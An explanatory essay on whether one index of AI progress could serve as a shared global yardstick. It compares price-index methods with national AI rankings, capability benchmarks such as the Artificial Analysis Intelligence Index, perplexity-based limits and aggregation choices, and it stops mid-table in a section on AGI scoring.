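# Can one index of AI progress serve as a shared global yardstick?

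## What is an index of AI progress, and what would people use it for?

An index of AI progress is a number that summarises how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, so that people can track change from year to year. Research groups, companies and universities publish several, based on very different evidence: test scores, the length of the jobs that AI systems can finish, investment, scientific papers and computing power. Governments, laboratories and the public have not agreed on any of them.

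### The consumer price index as a model

The most familiar index of this kind is the consumer price index, which most news about inflation is based on. Statisticians cannot observe "the price level" directly, so they choose a basket of goods and services that households buy, record each item's price, and weight it by the item's share of household spending. They set the total for a base year at 100 and report later years relative to it.

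Suppose a household spends 60% of its budget on rent, 30% on food and 10% on telephones. Over a year rent rises by 5%, food rises by 2%, and telephones become 10% cheaper. A price index weighted by this budget rises by 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points, from 100 to 102.6. For a household that spends 20% on rent, 70% on food and 10% on telephones, the same price changes give 101.4. Both figures are correct, so whoever builds the index has to decide whose spending counts. Spending also changes over time, as when households stop buying camera film and start paying for streaming, so statisticians periodically revise the items and weights and link the new series to the old one.

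Most of this vocabulary carries over to AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to test AI models, and it corresponds to one item in the basket. A composite index is one number computed from several measures, and a weight is the share that one measure has in it. Revision is harder for an AI index than for a price index, because a benchmark stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right.

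A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. For example, the price of a basket of goods is a proxy for the cost of living. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it captures, so it depends on the claim as much as on the number. A price index is a good record of what the basket costs but a much poorer record of how well off people are. Similarly, a model's score on a law exam can be accurate and still be weak evidence that the model could handle a client's case.

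### Three meanings of "AI progress"

People use "index of AI progress" to mean a measure of what the best systems can do, how much AI activity a country has, or how dangerous the systems are. These can easily differ. A country can have many researchers and busy AI companies without training any of the leading models. Capability and danger can differ too. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI laboratory Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether criminals can use a system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. If he is right, two equally capable models can carry quite different risks that no capability score will show.

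This mix-up is common. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, publishes a chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from spring 2026, describes investors, executives and safety campaigners reading their own expectations into the chart, from mass replacement of staff to an AI takeover. The chart's tasks cover programming and AI research, so it offers evidence about the first meaning in one field of work and little evidence about the other two.

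### What governments could do with measurements

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early general case for official measurement in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI relied on occasional meetings of experts, which was too slow. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes over time. With both, a government could check whether products comply with regulation, rank them so that companies compete on fairness or energy use, compare its research base with other countries', direct research funding, and get early warning of problems.

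They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the gap, surprised legislators would write hurried laws, and private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited them. The last prediction has come partly true. Information about AI and its risks has come mainly from AI companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR is a partial exception, since philanthropies pay for most of its work, though the companies give it free computing credits.

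In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could manage with the same access as any ordinary customer, a view that has dated badly. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outsiders find it hard to tell how fast it is going. Whittlestone and Clark asked for many measures. Their argument supports measuring AI but leaves open whether anyone should combine the results into one figure.

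### Four uses and what each demands

The least demanding use is informing the public, which requires a number that is easy to grasp and right about the direction and rough size of the change. METR's chart does this fairly well in its own field. The Star reports that the length of task AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months for years, and more recently every three to four. The chart correctly shows that AI systems now finish far longer programming jobs than they did a few years ago, although one critic, Nathan Witkin, called the method nearly useless.

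Tracking the pace of change is a more demanding use, because a step on the scale has to mean the same thing at the top as at the bottom. If the move from 80 to 90 is much harder than the move from 40 to 50, steady progress will look like a slowdown. For example, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, part of the evidence was that Anthropic's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had about doubled. The research group Epoch AI estimates the ECI from many benchmarks. That doubling is meaningful only if a point on the ECI represents as much ability in 2026 as it did in 2024.

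Comparing laboratories or countries requires testing them all under the same conditions. A laboratory can track its own progress for years with a private test, but it can't use that test to compare itself with competitors who have never taken it.

The most demanding use is triggering duties or restrictions. Some laws already impose obligations based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Amodei's November proposal goes further. As La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarizes it, regulators could block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A number used this way has to be precise near the threshold and hold up if a company with a lot of money at stake challenges it.

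METR's estimate for Anthropic is precise enough for the first of these uses but not for the last. METR estimated that the pace of research had doubled, but thought the truth could lie anywhere between a 30% speedup and a tripling. That is still news to a newspaper reader, since even the low end means acceleration. But no court could use the estimate to enforce a rule that a laboratory must stop when its research runs at more than twice the old pace, because the laboratory could be well inside the limit or far beyond it.

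The problems go beyond precision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that METR could not examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and could not publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Those are respectable reasons, but a regulator cannot enforce a limit with a number whose inputs the regulated company may withhold. Once a limit exists, the company also has a motive to influence the number, which it hardly had when the number only informed people.

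### Why the fourth use became urgent in 2026

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later reached 1,224. In the industry, "the frontier" means the most capable systems at a given time. The signers wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI development. Mowshowitz endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it concerns mechanisms for later use and does not call for a slowdown now.

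AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level". Pacing therefore requires someone to specify that level on some scale.

The calls grew more concrete in the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may work on the next one. Congressman Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".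 Casar's bill would need a measure as much as Amodei's thresholds do, because someone would have to determine which systems are too powerful.

Measuring AI progress is also getting harder, as METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### The case for one shared number, and the climate precedent

The main reason for a single shared measure is that no laboratory thinks it can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players both do badly because neither can trust the other to cooperate. A public figure would create common knowledge, meaning that each laboratory would see the number, know that its rivals see it, and know that they know it too. A laboratory that held back could then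 check whether the others were doing the same. A single number can also serve as a focal point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to, even where a different option would have worked as well. If there were a dozen indices, each laboratory could cite whichever one showed it complying.

The usual precedent comes from climate policy. In the Paris Agreement, governments pledged to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. States, companies and campaigners with very different plans could then describe success in the same way.

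After the release of OpenAI's model GPT-4 in March 2023, a contributor to an online forum for AI safety research proposed a counterpart. Humanity should limit the growth of training runs, the computations that produce AI models, to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the permitted growth is 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58, or 58% a year, which doubles the limit every 18 months. With 10^24 operations as the starting value for 2022, the limit F for a year Y is:

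log₁₀ F = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

For 2026 this gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The compute used in training runs was then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so under the target, ten years of growth at that rate would have taken twenty-five. GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations, would have been delayed until March 2029.

The proposal deliberately left out a policy for reaching the target and an official justification, so that people who disagreed about both could still support it. Its starting date was also deliberate, because if the limit started from whatever level training runs had reached on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by stalling. The choice of a base year, a technicality in price statistics, therefore affects the negotiation here.

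The comparison with temperature fails because AI capability has no physical unit. A degree is the same amount in Beijing as in Boston, and the same at 10°C as at 30°C, and carbon dioxide emitters don't design the thermometers. The forum proposal didn't specify a measure in its target, but suggested, as one candidate, a count of all the operations that went into a model. Operations can be counted, but better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so the count has to be corrected. If an innovation divides the number of operations a model needs to reach a given test score by r, the count must be multiplied by r.

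That correction brings the original problem back, because r comes from test scores. A new method might halve the computation needed for one benchmark and cut it to a tenth for another, so the same model would count double or tenfold depending on the benchmark. Leaving the correction out doesn't work either, because a limit on raw computation wouldn't restrict efficiency gains, which a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks make up a very large part of the recent acceleration. So the climate precedent is decent evidence that people can unite around a round number, but it doesn't show that AI has a suitable quantity to measure.

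### Five tests for a yardstick

The most recent candidate for such a quantity is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put forward in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in late November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it did not see in training; lower is better. Pachocki proposes that developers compare models by perplexity and agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On OpenAI's main evaluation data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

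His proposal is a convenient case on which to try out the five tests that any shared yardstick has to face.

The first question is *validity*, or whether the number measures what people think it measures. Pachocki concedes that perplexity corresponds to no task that anyone cares about, and that it misses the large gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. The omission is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

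*Comparability over time* requires that a given value of the index, and a given change in it, mean the same thing whenever they are measured. Text is never wholly predictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will accompany larger leaps in intelligence.

*Comparability across systems* is the same requirement applied to different developers, languages and kinds of AI. Laboratories train on different data and split text into tokens differently. OpenAI took its published figures from its own internal code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable measurements from other laboratories.

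A yardstick also needs *resistance to gaming*, which means that a developer should not be able to change the number without changing what it measures, or the reverse. Under a limit on perplexity alone, a laboratory could leave its predictor unchanged and work on step-by-step reasoning, which makes the model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki mentions "other measurements", which would have to cover this case, but he does not specify them.

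The last test is *acceptance by rivals*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field will agree on common limits, but Hindustan Times doubts whether Anthropic, or developers who publish their models for anyone to download, would accept a cap based on a measure that OpenAI proposed. These companies watch one another, and several are in the same country. Rival governments would also have to trust whoever runs the test.

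## What do the existing rankings of countries measure?

The oldest AI indices compare countries. They combine figures such as the number of scientific papers, private investment and internet speed into a national score, without testing any AI system. Governments use them to set budgets and plan strategies, and new ones appear every year.

### From Shoham's proposal to Stanford's annual report

In 2017 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham called for a factual record of developments in AI, covering investment, research output and technical achievements. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, counts him among the first to do so. Stanford researchers founded the AI Index that year as an offshoot of the university's One Hundred Year Study of AI, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

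Stanford's AI Index is an annual report. The 2026 edition has nine chapters and 423 pages, by Fudan University's count, and covers topics from technical performance to public opinion. It includes test results for AI systems, but Stanford does not combine them with the other data into an overall score.

Different countries lead on different measures. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the United States has higher-impact patents and more of the top models, while China has more papers, citations, patents and industrial robots. South Korea has the most AI patents per person. Anyone combining these measures into one number would have to decide how much weight to give each, such as how many industrial robots offset one top model.

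### How the Global AI Vibrancy Tool builds a score

The same Stanford team makes such decisions in a separate product, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks 36 countries. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. Shoham is one of the co-authors. Their 2024 edition used 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars":

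| Pillar | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 13 | journal papers, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 10 | private investment, job postings |
| Responsible AI | 6 | conference submissions on the subject |
| Infrastructure | 4 | supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 3 | laws passed, a national strategy |
| Public opinion | 3 | tone of social media posts |
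| Education | 2 | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Diversity | 1 | gender balance of AI talent |

Some of these measures are distant proxies. The team acknowledges, for instance, that conference submissions are weak evidence of how responsibly a country's companies build AI.

The calculation has three steps. First, the team puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

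If the leading country produced 60 notable models in a year and the last produced none, a country with 15 would score 25. The team then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and finally a weighted average of the pillars.

Four senior team members each proposed weights between 0 and 10, and the team adopted the medians. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because too few countries had good data. Where a country's figure is missing, the team fills in the median of the other countries, so a country with a below-median result on an indicator would score higher by not reporting it.

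The 2023 scores were 70.06 for the United States, 40.17 for China and 27.21 for the United Kingdom. Users can change the weights with sliders, and a small change can reverse the order of two countries with close scores. Suppose country A leads country B by 0.6 points overall, scoring 10 points higher in research and 10 points lower in policy. Moving 5% of the total weight from research to policy changes the gap by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, which puts B ahead. The same adjustment would barely affect the American lead over China. Larger changes in the weights can overcome large gaps. Fattorini and colleagues report that the United Kingdom leads in education, so a user who set the weight of every other pillar to zero would rank it above both the United States and China. Measuring per person instead of in totals raises small countries such as Singapore.

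*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent edition, which appeared in November 2025. Stanford had by then cut the scoring indicators from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* lists the top three as the United States with 78.60, China with 36.95 and India with 21.59.

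AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that India rose from seventh place to third. Yet Stanford's announcement of the previous edition, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, ranked India fourth. Stanford probably recalculated the earlier year with the new indicators. If so, changing the indicators alone lowered India's earlier rank by three places, which is as far as many governments could hope to move in several years.

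### The OECD.AI Index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, built its index for the narrower purpose of tracking how far countries have carried out five principles for government policy on AI. Under these principles, governments should invest in research, foster the data and computing that AI needs, create suitable rules, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. The five are among the ten principles in the Recommendation on AI that OECD members adopted in 2019. The OECD published the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026 (OECD, 2026).

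The OECD's index combines 28 quantitative and qualitative AI-specific indicators into a composite score for comparing countries. Some of the data comes from the OECD's database of national AI policies, and the rest is new. On an early project page, the OECD promised broader coverage, including all ten of its AI principles and as many countries as possible. The published version covers OECD members, which leaves out China and India.

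The OECD index's main advantage is its official standing. The OECD wanted a method that governments would endorse, and its staff presented the method and results to the organisation's working party on AI governance five times. Members are therefore more likely to accept it than a university's ranking. But a government can follow the OECD's Recommendation closely without having any advanced AI developers in its country. The OECD rates what AI systems can do on separate scales.

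### Why the rankings disagree

If several indices measured the same national quality, their scores should rise and fall together. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, tested this with five indices: Stanford's tool, an index of governments' readiness to use AI in public services by the consultancy Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index, a ranking of AI capacity by the news company Tortoise Media, and the OECD's older Going Digital indicators.

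The average correlation was 47%, and it fell to 33% when he added two indices of AI governance and responsible AI. A correlation of 100% means that two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0% means that they have no linear relationship. It is not the share of countries on which two rankings agree. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one index that the other accounts for, here about 22% and 11%.

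Correlations between individual pairs of indices differ widely from the averages. Oxford's index and the IMF's correlate at 93%, and Tortoise's and Stanford's at 88%, but Tortoise's and the OECD's correlate at only 5%. Levy Yeyati calculated each correlation from the published scores of the countries both indices cover, then took the simple mean of all pairs. Going from five indices to seven increases the number of pairs from 10 to 21, so the 11 added pairs must average only about 20%.

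This method gives only rough averages. Oxford and the IMF both cover more than 170 countries, from the richest to the poorest, and most measures of national development will agree across so wide a range. Any pair of indices that includes Stanford's tool shares at most 36 countries. Extreme scores also have a strong effect. Tortoise gives the United States 100, China 54 and the United Kingdom 30, so the top two alone could account for much of Tortoise's agreement with Stanford. Levy Yeyati also acknowledges that the Going Digital indicators are not specific to AI.

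The disagreement survives these objections, because individual countries' positions show it too:

| Country | Tortoise | Oxford | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 23 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| India | 10 | 45 | 65 |
| Estonia | 32 | 21 | 5 |

Levy Yeyati names five causes. The indices define readiness differently. They rely on data that are easy to collect, which favours countries that publish in English and overlooks informal businesses. They lag behind the technology by a year or more. They apply the same framework to Norway and Nigeria. They also reflect political assumptions about what a good AI economy looks like, and governments respond to those assumptions.

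Country size probably matters too. Stanford's default ranking uses many totals, such as papers and investment, while the IMF mostly uses rates, such as internet users per 100 inhabitants. A country of 1.3 million people like Estonia can do well on rates but not on totals. This would help explain why Stanford's score for research and development and the IMF's score for innovation and economic integration have a correlation of just 2%. The IMF's score also includes tariffs and capital controls, which have little to do with research.

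On the fifth cause, Levy Yeyati writes that governments "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens' needs. His clearest example is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 strategy for data and AI set the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also mentions Latin American governments that published strategies in English, with almost no funding, to be more visible in rankings like Oxford's. He calls that evidence anecdotal, and a stated target doesn't prove that a government spent money badly. Still, a government can raise its score on some indicators without anyone building or using more AI. Stanford's 2024 edition, for example, gave credit for having a national strategy and for mentions of AI in parliament.

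### A ranking that hardly moves

By contrast, Dubey and Chakraborty, writing for India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), seem to have found stable results. Their AI Composite Index combines AI patents per million people, venture capital for AI as a share of GDP, and the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. They take logarithms of the first two because a few countries have very large values, then rescale all three to a comparable spread and average them with equal weights.

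As a check, they set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of components capturing the most variation between countries. The resulting ranking correlated with the original at more than 99%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the method produced balanced weights, and a modest change of weights barely alters an average of the same three components. Suppose the three components have equal spread and are uncorrelated. An index that weights them 40%, 30% and 30% would still have a 99% correlation with one that weights them equally. Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% would give 94%. Both figures are higher if the components tend to rise together, as measures of national wealth and technology usually do.

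But if a rival index kept one of the three components and replaced the other two with unrelated measures, again with equal weights, its correlation with the original would drop to 33%. Dubey and Chakraborty can be right that their ranking is stable while Levy Yeyati is right that rankings disagree, because they test different weightings of one set of indicators and he compares different sets. A stable ranking under different weightings is not evidence that patents, venture capital and preparedness were the right things to count.

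Larger changes in weights can also reverse the order of two countries when the components conflict. China scores 54 on Tortoise's index and 64 on the IMF's, while Estonia scores 12 and 76. In a weighted average of the two indexes, Estonia leads if Tortoise's gets less than about 22% of the weight, and China leads if it gets more. No statistical check can settle which order is correct, because that depends on whether the question is about building AI or coping with it.

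Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), a trade-press opinion piece published in August 2026, is an extreme example of how rankings differ in what they include. It puts China first and the United States tenth, based on six equally weighted dimensions that include utilities and "operational sovereignty". Few people would conclude from this that nine countries have more advanced AI than the United States.

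### What a government can learn from a ranking

An index's component scores are more useful to a government than its overall rank. A ministry that finds its country strong in research but short of computing power can act on that, and it can track these indicators for years if their definitions don't change. Levy Yeyati goes further and proposes an index in which countries choose modules that match their own goals, such as innovation or social protection, and measure their distance from those goals without a league table. That would weaken the motive to chase rank, but it would also give up much of the comparability that a shared yardstick needs.

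Neither version would measure how good the AI systems are, and two countries can be far apart in AI activity but close in capability. In Stanford's most recent vibrancy ranking, which uses data up to 2024, the United States scores more than twice as high as China. Yet Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7% by March 2026.

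The vibrancy score also could not track progress over time, because its formula compares countries only with one another. If every country doubled its figure on every indicator in a single year, the highest and lowest values would double too, so the fraction in the formula would stay the same and every country would keep the same score.

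## What happens when test scores are averaged into one number?

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by giving every model the same benchmarks and taking a weighted average of the results. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, acknowledges that it may not suit every use but is confident that no existing metric is more useful for comparing models.

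### How the Intelligence Index is calculated

Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, contains nine benchmarks in four categories. Each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | office routines across several applications | 5% |
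| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | jobs done by typing commands into a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific jobs done the same way | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not inventing answers |
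| | HLE-Diamond | difficult academic questions | 10% |

The tests in the Artificial Analysis index are nearly all in English and mostly use text. Artificial Analysis tests other languages and speech separately, and those results don't affect the index.

The nine benchmarks don't share a scoring rule. On Terminal-Bench, a model earns credit for a task only if its work passes every automatic test. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective completed, but none for a task in which the model breaks a rule. GDP.pdf requires an answer to meet every criterion on a list, and the lists average about 13 criteria.

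These rules have a large effect on scores. Suppose each task has 13 criteria and a model meets each GDP.pdf criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will pass 0.9^13, or about 25%, of the tasks. If it improves to 95% per criterion, its score will double to about 51%. Under a partial-credit rule, the same improvement would raise its score by only five points.

AA-Briefcase is the only test whose result isn't a percentage. An AI judge compares two models' work on the same task and chooses the better one, and Artificial Analysis converts the outcomes into Elo ratings. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. For each comparison, the company draws one judge from a panel of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce the risk that a judge favours its own maker's models. It also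 converts the results of pass-or-fail checks into imaginary matches and adds them to the rating.

To combine this rating with the other scores, the company uses the formula

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. It fixes the scale by assigning 1000 to one reference model, GPT-5.5 at its medium effort setting, which therefore scores 0.25 and earns 3.75 of the 15 points available.

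The 2000 in the formula acts as a second, less visible weight. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. Under this formula, that lead adds 85/2000 × 15 ≈ 0.64 points on the index. Dividing by 1000 instead would raise this to 1.28 points, which is the same as doubling the benchmark's weight for every model that stays between the cut-offs.

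The last step is to average the four category scores. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. The average is 26.05, and the official index score is 26.0. The two can differ by slightly more than this because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model, while the published rating can keep changing. Mistral Large 4's index score is far from all four of its category scores. Someone who knew only the index score would estimate the model's science score at twice its real value and would not know that its knowledge work score is about three times its science score.

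### How weights decide who leads

Changing the weights of the tests can reverse the order of two models, as it can in rankings of countries. If model A scores 80 and 40 on two tests and model B scores 55 and 60, A leads by 60 to 57.5 with equal weights, but B leads by 58.75 to 50 if the first test counts for 25% and the second for 75%.

Changing the weights doesn't always change who leads. If A scored higher on both tests, it would lead under any weighting. Disputes over weights are therefore mostly about close competitors with different strengths, which are common at the top of the table and get the news coverage.

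A test's nominal weight is also a poor guide to its influence on the ranking. If every model scores between 60 and 62 on a benchmark that counts for 15%, that benchmark can separate them by at most 0.3 points on the index. A benchmark that counts for 10%, with scores from 20 to 60, can separate them by up to 4 points. As the leading models approach full marks on a test, it stops affecting their order, whatever its weight.

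### Three versions in a week

In early September 2026, the index changed twice during OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September. Artificial Analysis found at launch that Astra scored about the same on the index as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the technology and security news site OODA Loop. This was a poor result for a new flagship at two and a half times the price.

The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, in which Astra was four points ahead of Sol and second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 followed within days. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1 at 53.

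The weights had changed a good deal since June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1:

| Benchmark | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 10% |
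| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% |

In total, 49% of the weight moved from one benchmark to another between 4.1 and 4.3.

Artificial Analysis gave three reasons for version 4.2 of its index. GPQA Diamond was saturated, meaning leading models scored too high on it to be distinguished. The company also wanted harder, more realistic tasks, and more tests with private questions or answers to prevent gaming. It had been working on version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable through recent launches. But it said the leading models were improving so quickly that it needed an interim update immediately. The company described version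 4.3 as a continuation of the same work.

The objection is to the timing of the revision. The company had kept the index stable through earlier launches but revised it the day after this one, when it already had Astra's disappointing result. An index is useful partly because it can contradict what people expect. If its makers change the tests after seeing a surprising result, the index may end up confirming their own impressions.

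There is no good evidence that the company chose the changes to help OpenAI. The largest addition, AA-Briefcase, was in use by July and favoured Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 beats OpenAI's Astra on it. Some of the other changes did help Astra. It scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf against Fable 5.1's 26.2%, and 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 52.0%. Each of these leads is worth 0.7 points on the index. The reasons for the update may all be sound, but they would be more convincing if the company had published the date and the new weights before Astra came out.

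The tie at 53 also depended on how the tests were weighted. Fable 5.1 did better on SciCode and Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and each test counted for 10%. Moving five percentage points of weight from SciCode to Terminal-Bench would have shifted the gap by at least 0.35 points in Astra's favour, and the opposite change would have helped Fable 5.1. The tied models also differed for a buyer, since Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

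The revisions changed the level of the scores as well as their order, so an Intelligence Index score means little without its version number. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), from July, lists scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, which was harder, the same models scored 51, 50 and 47. In January, VentureBeat reported a similar reset, with top models at 50 or below on the new version 4.0. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page listed the older model at 57, four points above its September score.

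Smaller technical changes also affect scores. AI models mark many of the open-ended answers, and in August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of these graders with a newer one. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, more than the two points that separated the joint leaders from third place in September.

Version 5.0 of the index, released in October, included none of the nine benchmarks from June's version 4.1 in their original form.

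### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

All these versions use an arithmetic mean, in which a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on another of equal weight. This property is called compensation. A model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four tests has the same mean, 70, as a model that scores 70 on all four.

The geometric mean allows much less compensation. It multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root:

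(90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52

A geometric mean still gives the even model 70, but it gives the uneven model only 52, because it responds to the ratio by which each score changes. Raising the uneven model's weak score from 10 to 20 lifts its result to 62, while raising one of its strong scores from 90 to 100 lifts it only to 53. With an arithmetic mean, either improvement takes it to 72.5. A developer who wanted a better result would therefore work on the weakness if the index used a geometric mean, and on whichever score was easiest to raise if it used an arithmetic one. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income.

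The same choice has caused a dispute over how to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored AI models on ten abilities drawn from the theory behind most human IQ tests, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Their "AGI Score" is the arithmetic mean of those ten scores. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 58%.

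Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system can score well on this measure while completely lacking an ability that general intelligence requires. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so an average overstates what a system with uneven abilities can do.

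Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean M_p equals the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. When p is negative, low scores pull the result down even further. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
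|---|---|---|---|
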